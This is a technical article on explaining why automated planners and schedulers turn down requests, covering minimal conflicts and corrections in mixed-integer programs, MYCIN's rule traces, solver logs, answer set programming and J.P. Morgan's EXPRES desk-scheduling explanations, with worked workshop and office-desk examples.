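# Explaining why an automated planner did not grant a request: minimal sets of reasons

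## What a user asks when a planner turns a request down

Planners and schedulers are programs that work out which activities will take place, when, and with what resources. Organisations use them for staff rosters, food production and construction projects, and researchers have built them for university degree plans and for satellites that photograph the Earth. A plan can rarely include everything people ask for, so some requests are turned down, and the people who made them want to know why. They can't find the reason in the finished timetable, which lists only what will happen.

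Attempts to explain why a planner turned down a request draw on two bodies of research that developed mostly separately. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what people want to know when they ask why. Logicians and researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, have studied how to find the few requirements in a large collection that cannot all be met at once. An explanation program can combine the two by treating the user's question as one more requirement and looking for the existing requirements that conflict with it.

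### Decisions, hard constraints and an objective

Most schedulers' mathematical models of a workshop or university have the same parts. Variables stand for the decisions still to make. For example, one variable might record whether a student takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Hard constraints are the requirements that every acceptable plan must meet. The objective is the quantity the planner maximises or minimises when choosing among acceptable plans. Project schedulers commonly minimise the finishing time of the last activity. The degree planner in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) minimises the distance between the skills a student would acquire and the skills a chosen job requires.

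If the objective and the constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, they are linear. A model that is linear throughout, and in which some variables must be whole numbers, is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, write the general form on one line:

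minimise c·x + h·y, subject to Ax + Gy ≤ b

Here x is the list of whole-number variables and y the list of variables that may take fractional values. The lists c and h give the amount that one unit of each variable adds to the total being minimized, and each row of A, G and b makes up one constraint. Yes-or-no decisions need whole-number variables, since a plan can't include half a course in semester 4. These variables also make the problem hard. MILPs are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of them quickly, but programs called solvers, such as CPLEX and Gurobi, handle many practical cases. Given enough time, a solver reaches one of two results, and either can be the basis for a refusal. It returns a best plan, with a proof that no acceptable plan has a lower total, or it proves that the constraints are infeasible, meaning that no plan can meet them all.

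Suppose a workshop has one machine, open from 10:00 to 18:00, which takes one job at a time. The workshop has promised jobs B and C three hours each on the machine, at any time of day. A separate rule, which the manager could waive, closes the machine an hour early, at 17:00. A user asks for job A, which takes four hours and must end at 18:00. The scheduler returns a timetable with B from 10:00 to 13:00, C from 13:00 to 16:00, and no A.

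### A question with a foil

The user asks why the planner did not grant the request. According to the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and which answers are good depends on the "that". A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries. Both are causes of the same famine, but the two questions have different foils. A foil is the outcome with which the questioner compares the actual one, and a question with a foil is a contrastive question.

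On Lipton's account, a contrastive answer must cite something that made the difference. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford sent none. A wish to be near good friends does not, because Lewis had good friends in both places. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies the same test to telling a magpie from another bird. The magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan help, but its beak, feathers, wings and feet do not, because both birds have them.

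In the workshop, the opening hours and the limit of one job at a time correspond to Lewis's friends. They hold in the timetable the user received and would hold in any timetable with A in it. The actual timetable also satisfies the commitments to B and C and the 17:00 closing rule, but every timetable with A until 18:00 breaks the closing rule and at least one of the two commitments.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this literature to computer scientists, surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that contrastive questions are easier for a programmer to handle, because an answer needs only the differences between fact and foil, not the whole causal history. But people often leave the foil unsaid, and the right answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the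 door rather than leaving it shut, but a poor one to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some questions have no foil, because people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity, and that such questions call for an unbroken chain of causes. Both problems mostly disappear when a planner refuses a request, since the user has already stated the outcome she wanted.

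There is some evidence that people question plans in this way. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers classed 89.9 per cent of the 168 as contrastive and about a particular decision in the plan. That percentage depends on a broad definition of a foil. The largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action is in the plan "rather than not being used", and Miller reports Lipton's argument that using a foil of that sort amounts to asking for all the causes. Only 19 questions were about something missing from a plan, as a refused request is, probably because the participants were looking at finished plans and had not asked for anything themselves.

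However, a broad foil is less of a problem for a solver than for a person. "Some timetable with A until 18:00" covers many timetables, and a solver can answer the question for all of them in one run.

### Two conflicts and two corrections

To answer the user, a program adds the request to the model as a hard constraint and works out what follows. Job A then occupies the machine from 14:00 to 18:00. Suppose the opening hours and the limit of one job at a time are fixed, and only B, C and the closing rule are negotiable. These three form eight combinations, few enough to check by hand.

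| Requirements kept alongside job A | Can a plan meet them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | A runs from 14:00 to 18:00 |
| B | yes | B fits between 10:00 and 14:00 |
| C | yes | C fits between 10:00 and 14:00 |
| B, C | no | six hours of work, four hours free |
| closing rule | no | A runs an hour past closing |
| B, closing rule | no | A runs an hour past closing |
| C, closing rule | no | A runs an hour past closing |
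| B, C, closing rule | no | too little time, and A runs past closing |

Five combinations are infeasible, but three of them include at least one member that could be removed without making a plan possible. For example, {B, closing rule} stays infeasible without B. Only {B, C} and {closing rule} become feasible when any member is removed. A set like this is a minimal conflict. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, use the logicians' name, minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), and define it as an unsatisfiable set whose every strict subset is satisfiable. In optimisation the usual name is irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS).

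The user may care more about what would allow job A to run than about what blocks it. Waiving the closing rule and cancelling B would allow it, because C can then run from 10:00 to 13:00 and A can start at 14:00. Cancelling C instead of B also works. If only the rule is waived, B and C still need six hours and have four. If the rule stays, A runs past 17:00 even with B and C both cancelled. So there are two minimal corrections, {B, closing rule} and {C, closing rule}. A minimal correction is a set of requirements whose removal makes the rest feasible, where removing only some of the set would not be enough.

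Each correction shares at least one member with each conflict, or "hits" it. The correction {B, closing rule} shares B with the conflict {B, C} and the closing rule with the conflict {closing rule}. The correction {C, closing rule} shares C with the first conflict and the closing rule with the second. This holds in general, because if a correction missed a conflict, that whole conflict would remain among the requirements left, and no plan could meet them. Conversely, removing a set that hits every minimal conflict leaves requirements that are feasible together, because any infeasible set contains a whole minimal conflict.

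Each conflict also hits both corrections. {closing rule} shares the closing rule with both, and {B, C} shares B with one and C with the other. In general, the minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and vice versa. Gamba and colleagues credit this result to Reiter (1987) and to Liffiton and Sakallah (2008). A program that collects corrections can therefore assemble conflicts from them, as the integer program does when it finds the conflict with the lowest total weight for a logic puzzle.

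The conflicts and corrections depend on which requirements are open to discussion. If everything in the workshop is removable, including the request, the two conflicts grow to {A, B, C, opening hours, one job at a time} and {A, closing rule}. There are then five minimal corrections. One is {A}, which means withdrawing the request. The other four pair the closing rule with B, C, the opening hours or the limit of one job at a time. Holding A, the hours and the limit fixed leaves two of the five. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) gives the general pattern, in which fixing some requirements leaves a subset of the original minimal corrections, and a minimal set that shares a requirement with each remaining correction is part of a full conflict.

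Published methods differ in what they allow a conflict to contain. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2025) include only the linear constraints. Fischetti (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, also includes the limits on single variables and the requirement that a variable be a whole number, which makes the diagnosis more precise but much harder to compute.

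The answer also depends on the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. Suppose the user had asked why B got the machine instead of A. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2026) translate an "instead of" question into two constraints, one that enforces the missing item and one that excludes the item chosen in its place. When A is required and B is excluded, the commitment to B conflicts with these constraints by itself, and so does the closing rule. Job C is no longer part of the answer, because A and C fit into the day together.

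### Minimal does not mean smallest

{B, C} and {closing rule} are both minimal conflicts. The smallest conflict is the minimal conflict with the fewest members, which here is {closing rule}. If some reasons are harder to follow or less useful than others, a designer can attach a weight to each requirement and look for the conflict with the lowest total weight. If the closing rule has a weight of 5 and the two jobs have a weight of 1 each, that conflict is {B, C}, with a total of 2, even though it is not the smallest.

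Solvers do not normally look for either. Fischetti points out that the same model can have minimal conflicts of very different sizes, and that a common method, which deletes constraints one at a time, stops at the first one it finds. Finding the smallest conflict is NP-hard even when no variable has to be a whole number. The problem is open enough to be the topic of the 2027 Land-Doig MIP Competition, a contest for researchers in the field.

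A short conflict is easier to read, but it can mislead a user who wants to act on it. A user told only about the closing rule may persuade the manager to waive it, ask again, and find that B and C still block the request. Any one minimal conflict proves that the request is impossible under the current constraints, but it doesn't list everything that would have to change. Such a list may be too long to produce, since the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. A correction gives the user something to act on, because relaxing the constraints it names allows at least one timetable that includes A. The open-source solver SCIP has one command that returns a minimal conflict and another that returns the fewest constraints to relax.

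"Proof" also needs a small qualification, because most solvers calculate with rounded numbers. Fischetti checked competition instances in exact arithmetic and found one where a supposed conflict, accepted by the official checking program, was feasible. This is unlikely to matter in a booking system with hours and whole jobs, but it might in models with very large or very small coefficients.

### Impossible, or possible but worse

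So far job A has been impossible. Many requests fail more gently, because the planner could grant them and has something better to do. Drop the closing rule, and let B and C be optional jobs instead of promises. Job A is worth 3 points, and B and C are worth 5 each. Write a, b and c for the three decisions, each of them 1 if the job runs and 0 if it does not. The whole MILP is then:

maximise 3a + 5b + 5c, subject to 4a + 3b + 3c ≤ 8

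The constraint combines the opening hours and the limit of one job at a time into a single limit on total hours. This is enough here because any selection of these jobs that takes at most eight hours fits into the day with A at the end. B and C together take six hours and score 10, and adding A would bring the total to ten hours. If A is enforced, the remaining four hours are enough for only one of the other jobs, and the best score is 8.

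A solver can prove that 10 is the best score without trying every timetable. It first ignores the whole-number requirement, which gives a best score of 11.5 from B, C and half of A. This isn't a valid timetable, but it shows that none can score more than 11.5. The solver then considers timetables with and without A separately. Without A, the best score is 10. With A, the score is at most about 9.67, even if fractions of B and C are allowed, so the solver can discard every timetable that contains A.

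*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026), a study of satellite scheduling, separates the two kinds of failure by forcing the rejected order into the schedule. If the model becomes infeasible, the explanation is a minimal conflict. If a schedule still exists, the explanation lists the orders that drop out and the value lost. In the machine example, the explanation would be "adding job A would displace job B and lose 2 points". It could also name C instead of B, since the two jobs are worth the same.

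Sometimes a planner turns down a request even though granting it would give an equally good plan. If A's value were 5, A with B would score 10, the same as B with C. The solver would have several best plans and return one of them, so the correct answer to "why not?" would be that the user can have job A without lowering the score. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2025) list this kind of tie alongside requests that are impossible and requests that would make the plan worse.

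If A is worth 3 points again, granting the request is possible but gives a worse plan. Requiring a score of at least 10, the value of the best plan, makes it impossible. With A enforced, the limit on hours becomes 3b + 3c ≤ 4, so 5b + 5c can be at most 20/3, or about 6.67, but the required score means it must be at least 7. Since no plan meets both constraints, every method for finding minimal conflicts now applies. The conflict consists of the enforced request, the limit on hours and the required score. Dropping any one of them makes a plan possible: without the request, B and C reach 10; without the limit on hours, all three jobs run; and without the required score, A runs with B. Lera-Leri and colleagues include the same bound in their explanations, and their degree planner shows how well it works with real courses.

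They chose this route partly because, following Miller, they regard numerical comparisons as poor explanations. However, the three-member conflict shows only that A makes the plan worse, not by how much. A best score of 9 with A could have produced the same three members. The conflict also no longer includes B and C as reasons. When they were promises, each was a requirement that could appear in a conflict. Now they are only terms in the score, so a user who reads that there are too few hours for A at a score of 10 still has to work out whose jobs are taking up the day.

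## Rule traces: how MYCIN explained itself, and what a trace leaves out

The simplest way for a program to explain a result is to report the steps it took. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, did this with rule traces. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, and a rule trace is a record of the rules it applied. Although MYCIN didn't schedule anything, physicians could ask it why it had ruled something out, which is close to what a user asks when a planner refuses a request.

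### Up and down the chain of rules

Each MYCIN rule had a list of conditions, called clauses, and a conclusion with a number for how strongly the clauses supported it. The program reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify one and examined their clauses. If a clause depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal with rules of its own, and if those rules couldn't supply it, MYCIN asked the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes the "history tree" in which the program recorded each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and why any of them failed.

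Physicians could move around the tree with two commands, WHY and HOW. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it was working on. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, so if the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY went up one level, to the rule that used the organism's family to work out its identity. HOW went down the tree. When the physician asked how MYCIN knew that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited rule 27. For the gram stain, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered.

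These explanations took little work to produce because the rules used a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template. The program could therefore translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it. The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the book, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English version would help physicians too. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

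### Questions about what did not happen

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. A separate question-answerer accepted questions in typed English, including negative ones. It found every rule that could have led to the missing conclusion, then looked up why each had failed to do so. One physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The only rule that could have identified it, rule 33, required the organism to be a coccus (a round bacterium), and MYCIN had already established that it was not. When the physician asked why not, the program replied that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape. If someone asked why MYCIN had not identified the organism as *E. coli* when in fact it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion.

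These answers are in a sense contrastive, with streptococcus as the foil and the false clause as the difference. They are also arguably complete in the rules they cover, because MYCIN considered all the rules about a hypothesis and didn't stop when one succeeded. If each rule that could conclude "streptococcus" has a false clause, the rules can't reach that conclusion from the known facts. But the answers can omit reasons within a rule. MYCIN examined clauses in order and rejected a rule at the first false one, so a physician would read about one failed clause even if three would have failed.

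The team also found that the question-answerer ignored earlier exchanges, and that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program, but this result does not show that MYCIN's explanations were good enough.

### Why the rule, and why in that order

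The most thorough criticism came from inside the project. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules through a program called GUIDON. He was surprised how little the explanations helped students. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A trace can show that MYCIN applied this rule, but not that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could prescribe correctly without that information, so nobody had put it in. But a physician sometimes needs the reason for a rule to know when to break it, for example when an infection might kill the child and tetracycline would stop it.

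Clancey's other complaint was about strategy. MYCIN sensibly established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but the reason was hidden in the order its rule writers had given the clauses. Some of the ordering was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numeric order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It often asked about one thing first only because of a rule's number.

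In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey thought the distinction between a rule, its support and the strategy for using it had held up, but he no longer believed that a rule has one objective justification. People can rationalise the same rule in many ways, and he had come to prefer a record of what was wrong with the previous version.

Swartout (1983) reached a similar view in *XPLAIN*, based on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program explained its advice by translating its code and the steps it had run into English. For a patient with a thyroid condition, it printed that it had added the condition to "the reasons of reduction" and set a factor to 0.67. Much of this was bookkeeping, and none of it plainly indicated that the dose would go down. Swartout compares such a program to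 a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. He did no formal analysis, but he noticed that they mainly asked how the program calculated something, why its advice was reasonable, and what its own questions meant. A translation of the code can answer only the first kind of question. To answer the second, Swartout had another program write the adviser from medical facts and general principles, and record how it did so. When a user asked why the new adviser needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. It still couldn't help users who were confused about what a question meant.

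A solver doesn't remove the need for this kind of knowledge. A minimal conflict can include the workshop's 17:00 closing rule, but the user can't learn from it whether the rule exists because of noise, staffing or habit unless somebody has recorded the reason. The problem of order is different, as a small booking program shows.

### A clerk that stops at the first failed check

Suppose a rule-based clerk replaces the solver in the workshop, with B and C as promises and the closing rule in force. The clerk goes through a list of jobs and gives each one the earliest hours that suit it. Before booking a job, it checks whether the hours are free and whether the machine is open, and it refuses the job at the first check that fails. Job A can run only from 14:00 to 18:00.

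| Order of jobs | Check that comes first | Reason in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | free hours | C has the machine until 16:00 |
| C, B, A | free hours | B has the machine until 16:00 |
| B, A, C | free hours | the machine closes at 17:00 |
| any | closing time | the machine closes at 17:00 |

The request and the requirements are the same in every row, and each reason is true of the bookings at that moment. But whether the user is told about C, B or the closing rule depends on how somebody arranged the list and the checks. The user is never told that B and C block A only together. The clerk compares A with bookings it has already made, and the failed check doesn't show that C is in the afternoon only because B has the morning. A user who reads "C has the machine until 16:00" might reasonably ask the workshop to move C to the morning. The clerk would then put B in the afternoon and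 refuse A because of B.

A deeper problem is that C's afternoon slot isn't a requirement. The workshop promised C three hours at any time of day, and the clerk chose the afternoon. A trace can therefore give a reason for refusing a request that could have been granted, because it proves only that the clerk followed its rules. Suppose the closing rule is waived, C is off the list, and someone has booked B by hand from 13:00 to 16:00. The clerk refuses A because B has the machine until 16:00, exactly as in the second row, although moving B to 10:00 would make room.

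It helps to run every check and list all the failures. With the jobs in the order B, C, A, the list is C and the closing rule, which is one of the two minimal corrections. Dropping everything on such a list always makes room for the job, because the job then passes every check, though dropping less might be enough. But the explanation still omits B, which is half of the reason C is in the way.

A program that looks for a minimal conflict may also find a different one if it examines the constraints in a different order. But any conflict it finds rules out every timetable with A, not only the one the clerk was building.

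### The log of a solver

A MILP solver proves its result for every possible timetable, but its ordinary log contains very little. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* describes a log that adds a line every five seconds by default, giving the value of the best solution so far, the best value still possible, the gap between them, the average work per step and the time elapsed. A user can't tell from these figures which job or constraint blocked the request.

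Solvers can also keep a full record. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes certificate files that encode the whole branch-and-bound tree, the cases into which the solver split the problem, so that a separate program can check the proof. This gives a stronger guarantee than any MYCIN trace, but the files are impractical to read. In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), the certificates for one mathematical problem, divided into 38 parts, totalled 14 gigabytes, and earlier researchers had estimated over a terabyte for a single sequential run. SCIP's certificates also cover the model only after presolving, which transforms it before the search, so the constraints in the file may not be the ones the organisation wrote.

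Even a short record depends on arbitrary details of the solver's search. In the workshop with optional jobs, the solver's upper limit of about 9.67 for timetables with A can come from adding either B and a third of C, or C and a third of B. If the solver explores these timetables before it has found the score of 10, it must split the case again, on C if it found the first solution or on B if it found the second. The record could therefore feature a different job even though nothing about the workshop had changed.

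*Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) attributes some of the large differences between runs to ties of this sort. Reordering a model's rows or columns can make the search tree orders of magnitude larger, although the problem and its best value stay the same. In an example from *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026), only the solver's random seed changed between runs, and the number of cases it explored ranged from 2,837 to 3,794,640. The problem was the same in every run, so most of the differences between their records can't be part of the reason for a refusal.

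Traces do explain well why the program did what it did. They are easy to produce, because the program needs little beyond a record of its own steps, and they are faithful to the procedure. Swartout, despite his criticism, grants that an explanation made directly from the code is sure to be consistent with it, whereas canned text can stop matching the program when people edit one and not the other. Explanations built outside the solver carry a similar risk, and Khan's satellite study measured their failures. For the workshop manager, the clerk's trace would be the quickest way to discover that the clerk fills the day from the morning and never reconsiders a booking. The manager could then fix the clerk, which is more useful than a better explanation of its refusals.

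### Contrastive answers from rules

Rule-based systems can now explain a result without retelling the steps that led to it. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and constraints without specifying the order in which to apply them. A solver then looks for solutions, called answer sets, which are collections of facts that follow from the rules and break no constraint. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys 15 ways of explaining the results. Several produce a chain of rules much like MYCIN's answers to HOW, but one is for questions of the form "why X and not Y?".

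Their example is about the manager of the Bremen Town Musicians, from the Grimms' fairy tale. The manager sells every old donkey that isn't a musician, and every donkey he doesn't sell becomes a musician. A donkey over 10 counts as old, and a constraint forbids musicians over 21. They ask why the manager sells a 25-year-old donkey rather than making it a musician.

The method searches for a changed program in which the donkey is a musician and is not sold, keeping as many of the original rules as possible. It then compares how the two programs reach their results. The explanation has three parts: the rules that lead to the sale, the rule that would have made the donkey a musician, and the age limit for musicians, which is the only thing that must be removed. This last part serves as a minimal correction. For job A, the same approach would drop the closing rule and either B or C.

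Many other questions can be turned into questions about why no answer set exists. To explain why the manager sells the donkey, a program can use the enforced request again: it holds the other facts in the solution fixed, requires that he keep the donkey, and finds why this is impossible. Eiter and colleagues treat optimality in the same way. No method specifically explains why a solution is the best one, but a program can add a constraint requiring a strictly better solution and explain why none exists. In the workshop with optional jobs, the best score is 10, so the program would require at least 11. The limit on hours and the 11-point requirement then form a minimal conflict, however the solver reached the original timetable.

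Conflicts are harder to define for answer set programs than for MILPs. Adding a constraint to a MILP can only remove solutions, but adding a rule to an answer set program can create new ones. A group of rules with no answer set may gain one when other rules are added, so researchers have had to adapt the idea of a minimal conflict.

The software also lags behind the theory. Of the eight tools whose features Eiter and colleagues compare, only DWASP, a debugging tool, supports the penalties that programmers use to express an objective. Eiter and colleagues also think it is unclear how to show a set of conflicting rules to a non-expert. The approach has worked in product configuration, where such a set is easy to translate into an explanation.

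## Office desks at J.P. Morgan: choosing one reason for each desk

Rules and constraints are natural reasons for refusing one person's request to an organisation, but when a whole team wants the same thing, the obstacle is usually another person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, J.P. Morgan limited the number of desks in use to keep employees apart, and its AI researchers built a tool to decide who would come in on which day. Sameena Shah, a managing director in that group, said in eFinancialCareers' *JPMorgan bankers learn to work with expanding AI team* (2021) that the tool was needed because some people wanted Tuesdays, others needed three colleagues in on the same day, and spreadsheets could not handle these requests.

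*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca et al., 2022) describes EXPRES, a companion program for employees who didn't get what they asked for. For each desk in use on the day an employee wanted, EXPRES gives one preference of the person sitting there as a reason. Choosing these preferences, which it does with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), is a different task from finding a conflict among constraints.

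The bank has since stopped letting people choose their days. It told many of its more than 300,000 workers to return to the office five days a week from March 2025, but Beltran (2025) reported in *JPMorgan’s internal tool shows many offices aren’t ready* that the bank was still struggling to find room for them all.

### Eight employees and five desks

The planner has only three hard constraints. Every day, exactly as many people come in as there are desks. Nobody comes in on more days than the maximum they have set, or on a day when they are away. Everything else is a preference, and the bank ranks the preferences by type:

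1. a minimum number of days in the office each week
2. a desk on the day of an important meeting
3. a desk on the same day as a member of one's working group
4. a preferred weekday

The planner first finds the schedules that satisfy the most minimum-day requests. Among these it keeps the ones that satisfy the most meeting requests, then does the same for working groups and finally for preferred days. Each later kind of request only breaks ties, so satisfying one more meeting request outweighs satisfying any number of preferred-day requests.

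Pozanco and colleagues' main example is a team of eight sharing five desks for a week in November 2021.

| Employee | Minimum–maximum days | Away | Meetings | Working group | Preferred days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 1–2 | | Wed | 1 | Thu |
| George | 4–5 | Mon | | 1 | |
| Han | 3–4 | | Wed | 1 | Wed, Thu, Fri |
| Bob | 5–5 | | Thu | 2 | |
| Charlie | 4–4 | Wed | | 2 | Fri |
| Daphne | 2–3 | | Mon | 2 | Mon, Tue, Thu |
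| Alice | 2–4 | | Thu | 3 | Mon, Tue |
| Fei | 3–4 | | Mon, Wed | 3 | Wed, Thu, Fri |

Edith wanted a desk on Thursday, but the planner gave her desks on Wednesday and Friday and assigned the Thursday desks to George, Bob, Charlie, Alice and Fei. She asks why she didn't get one on Thursday.

### What counts as a reason

A reason in EXPRES has three parts: a preference *p* that the schedule satisfies, an assignment *a* of some person to a desk on some day, and the unsatisfied preference *u* that the employee is asking about. It means that, for assignment *a*, satisfying *p* kept the schedule from satisfying *u*. For example, Edith did not get Bob's desk on Thursday because Bob has a meeting that day.

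Whether a reason is well defined depends on three functions. INVOLVED returns the assignments that need a reason. If the request was for a particular day, these are all the assignments on that day, so Edith's question involves five. If the request was for a minimum number of days, they are everyone else's assignments for the whole week.

AFFECTED tests whether a satisfied preference has anything to do with an assignment. Bob's meeting on Thursday affects Bob's desk on Thursday but nobody else's. A working-group preference affects a desk if the person and the colleague they want to meet are both in that day. The test for minimum days is stricter, in that a person's minimum counts only if it equals the number of days they are available, because then they can't give up any day. George is away on Monday and wants at least four days, so he has to be in on the other four. Fei wants at least three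 days and is available for five, so Fei's minimum doesn't explain why Fei is in on Thursday in particular.

RANK requires the satisfied preference to be at least as important as the unsatisfied one. Edith's preferred day has the lowest rank, so any type of preference can be a reason for not granting it. If someone missed a meeting, the reasons could only be meetings or minimum days.

An explanation is a set of these reasons. Pozanco and colleagues call it complete if it has a reason for every involved assignment, and sound if every reason is well defined, meaning that it passes the three tests. Soundness in EXPRES is weaker than in logic, where the premises of a sound argument guarantee its conclusion. An explanation is optimal if the ranks of the preferences it cites have the lowest possible total. A minimum number of days has rank 1 and a preferred day has rank 4.

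For Edith's Thursday, these are the reasons that pass:

| Person at the desk | Well-defined reasons, with their ranks | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| George | minimum days (1) | 1 |
| Bob | minimum days (1), meeting (2), working group (3) | 1 |
| Charlie | minimum days (1), working group (3) | 1 |
| Alice | meeting (2), working group (3) | 2 |
| Fei | working group (3), preferred day (4) | 3 |

Taking one reason from each row gives 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 explanations, all complete and sound, with totals from 8 to 14. The optimal explanation uses minimum days for George, Bob and Charlie, a meeting for Alice and a working group for Fei. A template turns it into a sentence, without names if necessary: the five desks went to people with more important preferences, three because of their minimum days, one because of a meeting and one because of a working group.

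### The integer program

The MILP has one variable for each possible reason. The variable x(p, a) represents the yes-or-no decision to explain assignment *a* by preference *p*. The unsatisfied preference *u* is the same throughout.

| Line of the model | What it does |
|---|---|
| minimise the sum of x(p, a) × rank(p) | favours reasons of the most important types |
| for each involved *a*: the sum of x(p, a) over all *p* = 1 | gives every desk exactly one reason |
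| x(p, a) ≤ AFFECTED(p, a) | excludes a preference that has nothing to do with the desk |
| x(p, a) ≤ RANK(p, u) | excludes a preference less important than the refused one |

AFFECTED and RANK are constants, each 0 or 1, that the program computes before calling the solver. If either is 0, the variable must also be 0. The first line makes the explanation optimal, the second makes it complete, and the third and fourth make it sound.

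This model doesn't need a MILP solver. No constraint involves more than one desk, and the total is just the sum of what each desk contributes. The reason chosen for Bob doesn't affect the choice for Alice, so taking the lowest rank in each row gives the lowest total, 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. A short loop that keeps each person's most important satisfied preference would reach the same total as the solver. The whole-number requirement is also unnecessary, because a fractional mixture of two reasons for one desk can't add less to the total than the more important of the two would alone.

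The best explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Ranks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would give the same result as 1, 2, 3 and 4, since each desk's choice depends only on the order. The numbers do matter when comparing explanations that are not optimal. Pozanco and colleagues later showed employees two other explanations of Edith's refusal. One cites minimum days for George and working groups for the other four, for a total of 1 + 4 × 3 = 13. The other cites one minimum, two meetings, one working group and Fei's preferred day, for a total of 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 + 4 = 12. With the larger numbers, the totals would be 401 and 1,121, reversing their order.

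The total also can't make an explanation shorter, because five desks always require five reasons. The "best set" is therefore the one with the highest-ranked reasons. Grouping reasons of the same type makes the message easier to read, but it happens after the solver has chosen them.

An integer program becomes useful once the designer links the choices of reasons. Suppose a message may mention at most two types of preference. The model then needs a yes-or-no variable for each type, a constraint that allows a reason only if the message uses its type, and a limit of two on the sum of these variables. The reason for Alice now depends on the reason for Fei, because George's desk can only have a minimum-days reason and the only other type that covers both Alice and Fei is working groups. The best explanation within the limit cites three minimums and two working groups. Its total is 9, one more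 than before, but the message is shorter and no longer mentions Alice's meeting. A program could try every pair of types when there are only four. Finding the fewest types that cover every desk is a hitting-set problem, like the one that connects conflicts with corrections, and a solver is a sensible choice when there are many types.

Listing alternatives also links the desks, because after each answer Pozanco and colleagues forbid that combination of reasons and run the solver again. In Edith's case, the added constraint would allow at most four of the five variables set to 1 in the last answer to be 1 again. They suggest using the alternatives when a meeting is confidential, or when the employee doesn't share the company's priorities and would find reasons about working groups more convincing.

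### Would a swap have worked?

A well-defined reason shows that someone at a desk has a satisfied preference at least as important as the refused one, but not that granting the request was impossible. To find out whether it was, a program would have to put Edith in the office on Thursday and check how the rest of the week's schedule changed.

The table of preferences is small enough to check by hand. The eight minimums add up to 24 days and the week has 25 places, so only one place is spare. George, Bob and Charlie must be in whenever they are available, and Alice has a meeting on Thursday, so Fei's is the only Thursday desk Edith could take without making somebody miss a minimum or a meeting. Edith's maximum is two days and she needs Wednesday for her own meeting, so she would have to give up Friday, and Fei could take her desk that day. This swap would keep every minimum and every meeting.

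The planner prefers Fei to Edith on Thursday because of the working groups. Fei's reason alone doesn't explain this choice, because swapping the two would separate Fei from Alice on Thursday but bring Edith together with George, who is in her group. The planner still prefers Fei because Edith's place on Friday puts her in the office with both George and Han. If each pair of group members in the office on the same day counts as one satisfied preference, the best possible schedule satisfies 17 preferences, while the best schedule with Edith in on Thursday satisfies 15.

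So the refusal was correct under that way of counting. The optimal explanation rightly shows that four of the five desks could not change hands, but it omits Edith's two-day limit and everything about Friday. The swap would have been harmless without these. Pozanco and colleagues leave reasons that involve a chain of preferences, rather than a single one, to future work.

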